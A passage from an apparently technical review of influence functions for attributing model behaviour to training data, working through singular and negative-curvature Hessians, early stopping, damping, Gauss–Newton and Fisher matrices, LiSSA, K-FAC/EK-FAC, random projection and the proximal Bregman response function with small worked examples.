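The loss on point 2 is ½(1 + ab)², which rises at a rate of 1 as ab increases from 0, so the influence of point 1 on this loss is ½. If we remove point 1, the best-fitting model passes through point 2 and the loss there falls from ½ to 0, but the formula at the origin predicts no change.

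The formula fails because the parameters' movement, as a function of ε, has no derivative at ε = 0. For small positive ε, the new minima nearest to the origin are at a = b ≈ ±√(ε/2), a distance of about √ε away. An extra weight of 0.01 moves the parameters by about 0.1, which is 10 per unit of weight, and an extra weight of 0.0001 moves them by about 0.01, which is 100 per unit. This ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. If ε is negative, the nearest minima lie on the line a = −b.

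The predictions still respond smoothly, since they depend on the product of a and b, which is proportional to ε when each factor is proportional to √ε. The chain rule can't recover this response because it multiplies the derivative of the parameters with respect to ε, which is infinite, by the gradient of the loss, which is zero.

The answer of 0 is correct in the sense that the origin remains a stationary point whatever the weights are. But the extra weight adds a term −εab to the loss, which gives the Hessian at the origin the eigenvalues ε and −ε and makes the origin a saddle. Gradient descent that starts exactly at the origin stays there, but a run that starts slightly to one side usually leaves, though slowly. With ε = 0.01, its distance from the origin grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 100 units of training time. A short run could therefore agree with the formula even if a longer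 one contradicts it.

Away from the origin, the pseudo-inverse gives the right influence. At the point (a, 0), the gradients are (0, −a) and (0, a), and the only non-zero eigenvalue of H is 2a². The influence of point 1 on the loss on point 2 is

−(a)(−a)/(2a²) = ½

for every non-zero a. It is ½ at a = 0.001 and drops to 0 at the crossing. The parameters give some warning, because b moves by 1/(2a) per unit of weight, which is 50 at a = 0.01.

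The theorems that justify the pseudo-inverse exclude this case. Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that the non-zero eigenvalues at the minima stay above some positive bound, but the eigenvalue 2a² comes arbitrarily close to zero along the cross. The shape condition in Arbel and Mairal's theorem also fails, because the Hessian's kernel at the origin has two dimensions, while the minima for any given weights form curves, which have only one.

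Wang and Hao proved that a square-root response is the worst case in a related setting, where the measurements change instead of the example weights. They assume that the model fits the original data exactly and has a unique minimum nearby. If the Fisher matrix is singular but the model's second derivatives still constrain the Fisher matrix's kernel, changing the data by a small amount ε moves the parameters by at most about a constant times √ε. The part of this movement in the range of the Fisher matrix is at most proportional to ε, as is the whole movement when the Fisher matrix has full rank.

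The simplest example is a model that predicts w² and is fitted to a single measurement of 0. If the measurement changes to ε > 0, the best fit moves from w = 0 to w = ±√ε.

An imperfect fit can restore the ordinary response, because the prediction errors add curvature to the loss. Wang and Hao show that the movement is then proportional to ε up to a threshold, which is proportional to the size of the errors. Above the threshold, the movement can be proportional to the square root of ε. The first theorem does not cover the crossing minima, which meet neither of its assumptions, since the minimum is not unique and the fit is poor. The mechanism is the same, however, because the prediction errors at the origin are −1 and +1, so the curvature they add cancels.

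Networks can have similar crossings. For example, the model y = a·tanh(bx) has one at the origin whenever the best available fit is y = 0. Training is unlikely to end exactly at a crossing, but it can end close enough to make the parameters extremely sensitive to the weights on the training examples. Murfet and colleagues found signs of such crossings in a small ReLU network.

### Eigenvalues that are small but not zero

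If the smallest eigenvalue of H is positive, H is invertible and the derivation holds. But the formula divides by this eigenvalue, so when it is tiny, small errors in the gradients' components along its eigenvector can greatly change the computed influence.

The linear model with two nearly identical features shows how much this can matter. Its inputs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3.1), its targets are 1, 2 and 4, and the smaller eigenvalue of its Hessian is about 0.0017. The model fits all three points exactly with w_1 = −9 and w_2 = 10. A measurement error of 0.1 in the last target, making it 4.1, would change the coefficients to −10 and 11 and the prediction for the query (3, 0) from −27 to −30.

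Influence scores in this model are equally sensitive to small errors. If ∇φ has a component of 1 along the nearly flat direction, an error of 0.01 in the corresponding component of g_i changes the score by 5.7. An error of 0.001 in the eigenvalue could put its reciprocal anywhere from about 360 to 1,300, and an error of 0.002 could make the eigenvalue negative. Such errors come from rounding and from estimating the Hessian on a sample of the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, lists small eigenvalues as one reason the original formula performs poorly on neural networks.

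Small eigenvalues that come from a symmetry do much less harm. Return to y = abx and the three original points, and suppose training stops at ab = m, just short of the minimum or just beyond it. Write s for the slope of the loss with respect to m at that point. The Hessian is now invertible, and working out g_iᵀH⁻¹g_j gives the product of the two gradients in y = wx multiplied by

2m/(28m + s).

At the minimum, s is zero and the factor is 1/14, or 0.0714. When a = b, stopping at m = 1.2 gives a small eigenvalue of 0.2 and a factor of 0.0719, while overshooting to m = 1.25 gives an eigenvalue of −0.5 and a factor of 0.0704. The formula for the factor doesn't contain a or b separately, so it holds all along the valley. In exact arithmetic, the nearly singular Hessian of a symmetric model can therefore give almost the right influences. The influences can still be wrong because of numerical errors,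 or when a query's gradient actually has a component in the nearly flat direction.

### Negative eigenvalues

The remaining failures can occur even when the Hessian is nonsingular. If some eigenvalues are negative and none is zero, the linear equation has a unique solution and the stationary point has a derivative, but K need not be a Gram matrix and self-influences can be negative. A more basic problem is that the prediction describes the movement of a point where training would not stay.

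Suppose the loss has a local maximum along some direction, with curvature −1, and an example's loss increases to the right with gradient 1. Giving that example more weight should move the parameters left, but the formula gives −1/(−1) = 1, a move to the right. The formula computes how the maximum moves, and it moves right because the extra term raises the loss on that side. Gradient descent would move parameters near the old maximum to the left.

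In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found negative curvature in every language model pretraining run they examined, with models of up to 787 million parameters. The most negative eigenvalue was small in magnitude compared with the largest positive one, but the influence formula divides by the eigenvalue, so a small negative one has more effect than a large one. Training a little longer seems unlikely to fix this, because the Hessian's spectrum barely changed between the halfway point and the end of training in the transformer that Meterez and colleagues studied.

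Cai and colleagues also compared real training with training on a quadratic approximation of the loss. With a learning rate η, each step of gradient descent on the approximation multiplies the average displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −|λ| by 1 + η|λ|. If η|λ| is 0.001, the displacement grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 steps. A lower learning rate only delays this growth. Real training remained stable, so the approximation must become inaccurate along these eigenvectors. Near a saddle, the derivative in unrolled differentiation grows by the same factor at each step, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect it to diverge if training converges to a saddle.

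### Training that stops early

Assumption 2, that training ends at an exact stationary point, can fail whether or not H is invertible. Zhu and Cangelosi cite early stopping as one reason the Hessian is often singular or has negative eigenvalues. But in y = abx, stopping early makes a singular Hessian invertible, so non-stationarity and singularity need separate treatment.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) showed in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that the formula has a meaning even when the gradient is not zero. They require the gradient of the weighted loss to keep the value it had when training stopped, rather than to stay at zero. If H is invertible, exactly one nearby point ŵ(β) satisfies this requirement, and its derivative is again −H⁻¹g_i. The proof does not require a convex loss or a minimum. If H is singular, they hold the parameters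 fixed along the kernel of H and apply the theorem to the remaining directions, which is another rule for choosing among solutions.

A training run that stops early has no reason to keep its final gradient constant when the weights change, however. We can check this with y = wx and the three original points, where H is 14 and nothing is singular. Start at w = 0 and follow gradient descent in continuous time until w reaches 1.2, slightly below the minimum at 1.214. The gradient of the third example at that point is −1.2, so the formula says that w rises by 1.2/14 = 0.086 per unit of extra weight. To find the true rate, write β for the weight of the third point. The value of w after time t is

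w(t) = (5 + 12β)/(5 + 9β) × (1 − e^(−(5 + 9β)t)).

Differentiating this with respect to β at the original stopping time gives 0.116. The influence formula gives about three quarters of the true effect, even though w is within 1.2% of its final value, because it leaves out a change in training speed. Extra weight on the third point raises the minimum but also makes the loss steeper, so the run gets closer to the minimum in the same time.

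Assumption 4 can fail even when the Hessian is invertible and the old parameters are an exact minimum. Schioppa and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees a stationary point near the old one, but not that retraining from scratch would reach it. A new run could end at a copy of the old minimum with the hidden units reordered, which would leave the predictions unchanged, but it could also end at a minimum that represents a different function, and no derivative at the old parameters can predict the resulting change.

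## Making the matrix invertible: damping, Gauss–Newton, truncation and projection

A neural network's Hessian H has zero eigenvalues, usually some negative ones, and far too many entries to store. Practical influence methods therefore replace H⁻¹ with a different matrix, and most make several changes at once. Grosse and colleagues, for example, scored the passages behind the shutdown reply by dropping part of the Hessian, damping the rest, treating each layer separately and approximating each layer's matrix by a product of two small ones. Below, μ denotes an eigenvalue, because λ usually denotes damping.

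### Damping

Damping adds a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry of H before inverting it:

influence of example i on φ = −∇φᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g_i.

Damping leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and raises every eigenvalue by λ, so a direction with curvature μ is weighted by 1/(μ + λ) instead of 1/μ. This makes little difference when μ is much larger than λ, but when μ is much smaller, the weight is close to 1/λ.

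Damping limits the damage from eigenvalues that we can't measure accurately. In the linear model with two nearly identical features, an error of 0.001 in the smaller eigenvalue could put its reciprocal anywhere from about 360 to 1,300. With λ = 0.1, the same error leaves the factor between 9.7 and 9.9. But the correct factor without damping was about 570, so damping stabilizes the score by removing most of that direction's contribution.

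As λ shrinks to zero, the damped score approaches the pseudo-inverse score, provided that the training gradient lies in the range of H. As λ grows, the score becomes proportional to the plain inner product of the two gradients. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) gave an influence of zero. With λ = 1, K_ij becomes 100/101 − 1/2 ≈ 0.49, so the two examples now appear to help each other.

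Damping also makes the scores depend on how we parametrise the model. The influence Gram matrix is the same in all smooth coordinates because the Hessian and the gradients change together, but the term λI does not change with them. In the model y = abx, fitted to our three points, every gradient lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 14(a² + b²). Damping therefore multiplies every influence by

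14(a² + b²) / (14(a² + b²) + λ).

With λ = 14 and a = b ≈ 1.10, the factor is 34/48, so the damped influence is 71% of the undamped influence. It is 99% at a = 10 and b ≈ 0.12, and 50% if we write the model as y = wx, although the fitted line is the same in all three cases. Damping doesn't change the ranking of the examples here because every score shrinks by the same factor. In a network, rescaling one ReLU unit changes some eigenvalues and not others, so it can change the ranking too.

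Damping does not reliably fix negative eigenvalues. If training on y = abx overshoots to a = b with ab = 1.25, H has eigenvalues 35.5 and −0.5, so damping with λ = 0.5 turns an invertible matrix into a singular one. To make the matrix positive definite, λ must exceed the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue. Klochkov and Liu point out that this value is not necessarily small in practice.

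The derivation does not determine λ. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how λ affects the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. In one test, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best value varied between datasets and models, and finding it by trial and error requires the retraining that influence functions are meant to avoid. As λ increases, the LDS typically rises to a single peak and then falls. Wang, Deng and colleagues analysed the slope of this curve and derived a way to choose λ without retraining.

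We can also interpret λ as the strength of a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters or, as Kreer and colleagues show, as the strength of a prior centred on them.

### Gauss–Newton and Fisher matrices

The Hessian's negative eigenvalues come from the network's own second derivatives. The split we made for squared loss extends to other losses. With J and D as in the dual form (the gradients of the outputs, and the second derivatives of the losses with respect to the outputs), and r_k now the derivative of the loss with respect to output f_k,

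H = JᵀDJ + Σ_k r_k ∇²f_k.

The Gauss–Newton matrix G = JᵀDJ keeps only the first term. If the loss is convex in the outputs, D has no negative eigenvalues. Then uᵀGu = (Ju)ᵀD(Ju) ≥ 0 for any direction u, so G has no negative eigenvalues either.

The Gauss–Newton matrix G still has zero eigenvalues. If a small step along u leaves every training output unchanged to first order, then Ju = 0 and so Gu = 0. Symmetry directions meet this condition at all parameter values. In y = abx, the Hessian's smaller eigenvalue was 0.2 when training stopped early and −0.5 when it overshot, but G's is 0 in both cases. Gauss–Newton removes the spurious curvature that unfinished training creates along the valley, but G is still singular. Most methods therefore add damping, because G + λI is positive definite for every positive λ.

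How much we lose by dropping the second term depends on the network. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, describe three situations in which the loss is small or confined to part of the matrix:

- If the network fits every training example almost perfectly, the r_k are close to zero.
- If the network is wide enough to behave like its first-order expansion, the second derivatives ∇²f_k are close to zero.
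- If the activation function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is, the second derivatives within a layer vanish, although those between layers need not.

The model y = abx is an example of the third case, because the second derivatives of its output in a alone and in b alone are zero, leaving only the mixed one. Outside these cases, the dropped term can contain real curvature, both positive and negative.

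For squared loss with unit noise, and for the softmax outputs of a language model, G equals the Fisher information matrix summed over the training inputs, so we can estimate G from gradients alone. For each training input, we draw an output from the model's own predictions and compute the gradient of the loss on that output. We then multiply each gradient by its transpose and add up the results.

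Using the real training outputs saves a step but gives a different matrix, S, the sum of g_ig_iᵀ, often called the empirical Fisher. For y = wx on the three points, G is 14 but S is only 1.93, so using S makes the scores about seven times too large. With squared loss, S also shrinks to zero as the fit becomes exact, whereas G does not. Grosse and colleagues avoid these problems by drawing outputs from the model.

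### Truncation and the pseudo-inverse

Instead of raising small eigenvalues, we can ignore them. Truncation keeps the eigenvectors v_k whose eigenvalues are larger in size than a threshold and discards the others:

influence of example i on φ = −Σ (∇φᵀv_k)(g_iᵀv_k)/μ_k, summed over the eigenvectors kept.

Truncation predicts how the model would respond if its parameters could not move along any discarded eigenvector. The pseudo-inverse is the special case in which we discard only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are exactly zero. We still need a threshold to compute it numerically, because rounding turns zero eigenvalues into small nonzero numbers.

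Damping and truncation treat small eigenvalues in opposite ways. With λ and the threshold both set to 0.1, they use these factors:

| Curvature μ | Exact factor 1/μ | Damping | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 0 | none | 10 | 0 |
| −0.05 | −20 | 20 | 0 |

Truncation gives sensible results if a clear gap separates the curved directions from the flat ones. The measured spectra of language models show no such gap, so a small change in the threshold can add or remove many directions, each multiplied by a large factor. Truncation also depends on the parametrisation. With a threshold of 100, it sets every influence in the model y = abx to zero at a = b, where the eigenvalue is 34, but gives exactly the right influences at a = 10, where the eigenvalue is 1,400.

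Computing all the eigenvectors of a large Hessian is impractical, but the Arnoldi method finds the leading ones. For a symmetric matrix, it is equivalent to the Lanczos method.

1. Use Lanczos steps to approximate the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
2. Replace each gradient with its k components along these eigenvectors.
3. For each training example, multiply its components by those of the query, divide by the eigenvalues and add up.

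After step 2, each example takes only k numbers to store, but the eigenvectors take as much memory as k copies of the model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, on a small transformer, the Arnoldi method gave poor estimates and used about 120 times as much compute per pair of examples as EK-FAC, a factored approximation described below.

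The discarded directions also seem to matter for predicting the effect of retraining. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on images of digits and clothing and computed scores from only those eigenvectors whose curvature exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. The eigenvectors were approximate, so the test does not isolate the exact low-curvature directions, but it is evidence against methods that keep only the directions of highest curvature.

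### Solving the equations step by step

For each query, we need only the vector x that solves

(G + λI)x = ∇φ.

Iterative solvers find x by multiplying G by one vector after another. Klochkov and Liu compute each product with three forward passes through the network and one backward pass.

The conjugate gradient method solves the equation by minimizing a quadratic function. Each step minimizes the function along a new direction, chosen so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic, the method needs at most as many steps as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues. But it relies on exact matrix–vector products, each of which requires a pass over all the training data, and it works poorly with noisy estimates from smaller samples, so researchers seldom use it on large networks.

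Koh and Liang preferred a method that tolerates samples, known as LiSSA. Start with x = 0 and repeat

x ← x + α(∇φ − (G̃ + λI)x),

where G̃ is an estimate of G from a fresh batch of data and α is a step size below 1/(μ_max + λ), with μ_max the largest eigenvalue of G. The update stops changing x, on average, when x solves the equation. Written out, the steps add up the terms of a geometric series for the inverse.

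Progress is slowest in flat directions. After J steps, a direction with curvature μ has the factor

(1 − (1 − α(μ + λ))^J) / (μ + λ).

With α = 0.001, J = 500 and no damping, the component along a direction of curvature 0.01 is multiplied by 0.5 instead of 100. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that stopping after J steps is roughly the same as increasing the damping λ by 1/(αJ), which is 2 in this example. A researcher who sets a small λ and stops early therefore unknowingly applies much more damping than intended.

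LiSSA had a reputation for unreliability, partly because users guessed its settings. Klochkov and Liu derived them from the largest eigenvalue of G, μ_max, and its trace, which both take little compute to estimate. The number of steps should be roughly 2μ_max/λ, so halving the damping λ doubles the computation. The batch size should be at least about twice the trace divided by μ_max, because with smaller batches the method may fail to converge even when α is small enough. With λ = 5 (on the averaged loss), they recommend 150 steps for an image classifier with 11 million parameters. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they recommend 2,000 steps with batches of at least 200 tokens. Each new query requires running all the steps again.

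### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Factored approximations require most of their computation only once per model, so each further query takes little compute. One such method, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), comes from optimisation research, and Grosse and colleagues used its refinement, EK-FAC, for language models.

Consider a layer that multiplies M inputs by a P × M matrix. For one example, let a be the vector of inputs and s the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's P outputs. The gradient with respect to the layer's parameters consists of all the products of an entry of s with an entry of a. The layer's block of G is therefore the average of a product of four such entries, two from a and two from s. K-FAC makes two approximations:

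1. Ignore the curvature between different layers, so that G becomes a set of separate blocks, one per layer.
2. Treat a and s as independent, so that each block becomes A ⊗ S_out, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S_out the average of ssᵀ. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of A multiplies a full copy of S_out.

To apply the inverse to a gradient, we arrange the gradient as a P × M matrix V and compute S_out⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, while A and S_out have 10⁶ each. Inverting the two small matrices takes on the order of 10⁹ operations, compared with 10¹⁸ for the full block.

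Ignoring the curvature between layers can change the scores a lot. In the model y = abx, with a and b as separate layers, dropping the off-diagonal entries of the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves 14b² and 14a² on the diagonal. Every influence is then exactly twice its correct value, wherever training ended, because each layer's term gives the full response with the other layer held fixed, and the formula adds the two terms. Doubling every score doesn't change their ranking, but in a real network the factor may vary between scores.

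The independence assumption can also fail. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and a and s are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average of a²s² is ½ if a and s are always equal and 0 if they are never both 1, but K-FAC gives ½ × ½ = ¼ in both cases.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, fixes this example. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S_out but measures the curvature along each of them directly:

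1. Compute the eigenvectors of A and of S_out.
2. Express many sampled gradients in terms of products of these eigenvectors.
3. Average the squares of the components, which gives one corrected eigenvalue for each parameter.
4. For a query, express ∇φ in the same way, divide each component by its corrected eigenvalue plus λ, and convert back.

EK-FAC can't recover the true eigenvectors if they are not products of this kind. Storing its eigenvectors and eigenvalues also takes three times as much memory as the layer's parameters when the layer has equally many inputs and outputs, and 5.25 times as much when it has four times as many outputs as inputs.

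In a transformer, the same parameter matrix in a layer processes every token, so the gradient of a sequence is a sum over tokens. With T tokens, the layer's curvature is T times that of a single token if their contributions are independent, and T² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues compute the eigenvectors as if tokens were independent, but use whole-sequence gradients to measure the eigenvalues. They apply the method only to the feed-forward layers and treat the attention parameters as fixed.

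### Whether a more accurate matrix gives better scores

The influence formula rests on assumptions that networks violate, so a closer approximation to the Hessian might not improve its predictions. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute everything exactly, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They started with the exact Hessian and simplified it one step at a time until they reached K-FAC. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 models to measure the LDS. They used no damping and inverted each matrix by truncation with a threshold of 0.0001.

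More accurate matrices generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by Gauss–Newton in separate blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For a network with eight hidden layers, the total drop in LDS from the Hessian to K-FAC divides up as follows:

| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
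| Gauss–Newton to separate blocks | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Separate blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the negative entry is a slight improvement. The percentages are shares of a gap that narrows during training. Early in training, the prediction errors are large, and so is the term that Gauss–Newton drops. By the end of training, most of the gap comes from ignoring the curvature between layers and from K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues.

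Hong and colleagues also measured how far each approximate inverse was from undoing the Hessian, but this error is a poor predictor of the drop in LDS. After 10 epochs, the Gauss–Newton step contributed under 4% of the error but 72% of the drop. The K-FAC eigenvalue step accounts for between 18% and 39% of the loss in influence quality in these runs, although their abstract attributes most of the loss to it.

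The benefit of the eigenvalue correction may not carry over to language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) worked with GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and used plain K-FAC because the correction did not clearly improve their results. The two findings are not directly comparable, since they compressed and normalised the gradients first, and checked whether high-scoring sentences contained the grammatical feature or fact in question instead of computing an LDS.

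Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found a way to improve on EK-FAC by spending more computation. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up the iterative solver:

x ← x + α(P + λ̃I)⁻¹(∇φ − (G̃ + λI)x),

where P is the EK-FAC approximation to G and λ̃ is its damping. If we start at x = 0 with α = 1 and λ̃ = λ, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct it, and the solution they approach does not depend on P.

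The rescaling speeds up convergence by making the curvatures more similar. If G has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.1, plain LiSSA needs α below 0.01, so each step removes at most a thousandth of the error in the flatter direction. If P is within a factor of two of the true curvature in both directions, the rescaled curvatures lie between ½ and 2, and a few dozen steps are enough for both. Real networks are less favourable than this example, but ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, whereas plain LiSSA can take thousands.

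ASTRA raised the LDS in almost all the settings that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tried, to around 0.5 in many of them. The largest gain was on a convolutional image classifier, for which EK-FAC has to make further assumptions. ASTRA scores averaged over several training runs reached an LDS of 0.6 there, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Both methods used the same damping, so the improvement comes from solving the same equation more accurately. Together with the results of Hong and colleagues, this is good evidence that part of the inaccuracy of influence scores comes from numerical shortcuts rather than the formula.

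### Random projection

However we treat the matrix, we still need the gradient of every training example we want to score. Grosse and colleagues estimate that, for each query, computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. They either limited the search to the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, or processed many queries together so that they computed each training gradient only once. Storing the gradients is also difficult, because one gradient for a model with 100 million parameters takes up about 400 megabytes.

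Random projection shrinks each gradient to a short list of numbers, called a sketch, by multiplying it by a random matrix. A sketch of 4,000 numbers takes 16 kilobytes. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built an attribution method on this idea. For a classifier, let f be the log-odds the model gives to the correct label, and q_i the corresponding probability on training example i. The method has five steps:

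1. Train several models on random subsets of the data.
2. For each model, compute the gradient of f on the query and on every training example, and multiply each by the same random matrix to get sketches z and z_i of length m.
3. Add up z_iz_iᵀ over the training examples to get an m × m matrix, and invert it.
4. Give example i the score zᵀ(Σ_j z_jz_jᵀ)⁻¹z_i(1 − q_i).
5. Average over the models and set the smallest scores to zero.

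The gradient of example i's loss is −(1 − q_i) times the gradient of f, so step 4 is the influence formula with f as the observable and a sketched Gauss–Newton matrix in place of H. Park and colleagues left out the matrix D and the leverage correction because neither made much difference in their tests. Training the models takes most of the compute. On one image dataset, 100 separately trained models gave an LDS of 0.355, and 100 checkpoints from only five training runs gave 0.329.

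The usual justification for sketching is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which says that a random projection approximately preserves the inner products of n vectors if the sketch length is a modest multiple of log n. Hu and colleagues point out that influence depends on the inverse of a matrix, which the lemma does not cover. They study the score

(Pg)ᵀ(PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Pg′),

where P is now the random m × p matrix, F is a curvature matrix such as G or S, and g and g′ are the gradients of a training example and a query.

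Without damping, they prove that sketching preserves all scores between gradients in the range of F without error if and only if P is injective on that range, meaning that no two vectors there have the same sketch. If P is not injective, no bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients. For example, let F be the identity on two parameters, and let the sketch add the two components of each gradient. The gradient (1, −1) has a self-influence of 2, but its sketch is 0, so its estimated self-influence is 0. Injectivity requires the sketch length m to be at least the rank of F. In a network with more parameters than examples, the rank of S is typically close to n, so each sketch needs about as many entries as the dataset has examples, which removes most of the saving.

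With damping, the required length depends instead on the effective dimension

d_λ = tr(F(F + λI)⁻¹) = Σ_k μ_k/(μ_k + λ).

(The effective dimension p* in the sampling bound by Fisher and colleagues is a different quantity.) A direction much steeper than λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much flatter adds almost nothing. If F has eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, its rank is 5, but with λ = 1 the effective dimension is 2.5. Hu and colleagues prove that a sketch length of order d_λ/ε² is enough, with high probability, to keep the error below

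ε√(gᵀF⁺g)√(g′ᵀF⁺g′)

for all gradients in the range of F. They also show that for Gaussian projections no shorter length works in every case. The bound uses the undamped self-influences, which makes it weak for gradients that lie mostly in very flat directions, where the permitted error can exceed the damped score itself.

This result helps explain why lengthening the sketch beyond a certain point lowered the LDS, even though longer sketches preserve more information. Park and colleagues had left this question open. Wang, Deng and colleagues traced the drop to insufficient damping. The matrix in step 3 gets closer to singular as the sketch gets longer, but with a well-chosen λ, longer sketches give better scores. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ first, using a long sketch and a small validation set, and then setting the length to a multiple of d_λ. In their experiments, the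 multiple had to be between 10 and 100 to come close to the best LDS. The λ that made sketching most accurate was larger than the one that best predicted retraining. Strong damping makes the score easy to approximate because it suppresses the flat directions, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that those directions are informative.

Sketching causes a further error when the query's gradient has a component in the kernel of F. Without sketching, that component adds nothing to the score, but a random projection mixes the kernel with the range. Take the linear model trained on two examples with input (1, 0), where the pseudo-inverse gives the first example no influence on the query (0, 1). If the sketch adds the two components, the gradients of the first example and the query both become 1, the matrix becomes 2, and the influence becomes −½. Hu and colleagues show that this error shrinks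 in proportion to 1/√m. Their guarantee for such queries again requires m to grow with the rank of F, not just with the effective dimension d_λ, although in their experiments the total error began to fall once m was comparable to d_λ.

For language models, even the random matrix is too large to store, so researchers project each layer's gradient with two small matrices, one on each side. Sindlinger and colleagues compress gradients this way before applying K-FAC. The theory of Hu and colleagues covers this combination, but not EK-FAC. With two small matrices, the sufficient sketch length grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so halving the guaranteed error ε requires sketches 16 times as long instead of 4 times.

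## What question the repaired formula answers

The damped Gauss–Newton score, −∇φᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g_i, is now the derivative of something other than ordinary retraining. We need to know what that is before we can judge whether a score is accurate or useful.

### Retraining that stays close to the old model

Take damping first, and suppose that ŵ is a local minimum of the training loss L. Start at ŵ and minimise

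L(w) − εℓ_i(w) + (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²,

where ε is the weight we take away from example i, so ε = 1 removes it. The last term penalises distance from the old parameters and adds λI to the Hessian. If H + λI is positive definite, the implicit function theorem gives (H + λI)⁻¹g_i as the rate at which the minimum moves with ε. The damped formula therefore predicts the result of retraining with this penalty.

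If training stopped early, minimising this objective would also finish the training, which has nothing to do with removing an example. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, therefore replaced the training loss with a term that ŵ already minimises. Their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise

Σ_j B_j(f(w, x_j), f(ŵ, x_j)) − εℓ_i(w) + (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²,

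where f(w, x_j) is the network's output on input x_j. The function B_j is a Bregman divergence. With ℓ_j(y) as the loss on example j when the output is y,

B_j(y, y′) = ℓ_j(y) − ℓ_j(y′) − ∇ℓ_j(y′)ᵀ(y − y′),

which is the height of the loss at y above its tangent at y′. If the loss is convex in the output, this is never negative, and it is zero when y = y′. For squared loss it equals ½‖y − y′‖². For a softmax classifier it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The correct labels have dropped out of both expressions, so minimising this term amounts to training the network on its own old predictions. The middle term rewards a higher loss on example i. The PBRF thus describes a model that fits example i less well but otherwise changes its predictions and parameters as little as possible.

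To derive the formula, note that ŵ minimises the objective at ε = 0, whether or not training had finished. The Hessian of the Bregman term is

JᵀDJ + Σ_k s_k ∇²f_k,

where s_k is the derivative of the divergence with respect to output f_k. At ŵ every divergence is at its minimum, so every s_k is zero and only G = JᵀDJ remains. The Hessian of the whole objective is therefore G + λI, and the parameters move at the rate (G + λI)⁻¹g_i as ε increases. For ordinary retraining, the Gauss–Newton matrix was an approximation that dropped part of the Hessian. For the PBRF it is exact. Bae and colleagues reach the same formula by replacing the network with its first-order expansion and the loss with a quadratic, and then solving for the minimum.

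This definition handles several problems with singular models. Grosse and colleagues note that free retraining has no unique response when H is singular. In y = abx, the Bregman term is also constant along the valley, but the penalty on distance selects one point. In the linear model trained only on the input (1, 0), the formula gives every training example zero influence on the query (0, 1). That is correct for the PBRF, because nothing in its objective moves the second parameter.

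However, the penalty measures distance in the parameters we chose, so the counterfactual depends on that choice. The same damping left 71% of the influence at one point of the valley and 99% at another. Both points represent the same line, but each has its own PBRF, and each figure is correct for the PBRF at its point.

A correct derivative can also fail to predict the effect of removing a training point. For y = abx at the origin, trained on the contradictory points (1, 1) and (1, −1), the formula gave an influence of zero. With damping λ, the PBRF stays at the origin as long as ε is at most λ, so zero is the correct derivative. But if λ = 0.1 and we remove the first point completely, the PBRF moves to ab = −0.9, and the loss on the second point falls from 0.5 to 0.005.

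### The gap between the PBRF and retraining

Bae and colleagues split the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. To measure them, they change one thing at a time:

1. The warm-start gap comes from starting at ŵ instead of at the original random initialisation.
2. The proximity gap comes from adding the penalty on distance.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman term.
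4. The linearisation error comes from replacing the PBRF with its straight-line approximation.
5. The solver error comes from computing that approximation with an iterative method, LiSSA.

They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how far the network's outputs on the training set moved at each stage. The table gives the average distances for five of their models. Output scales differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

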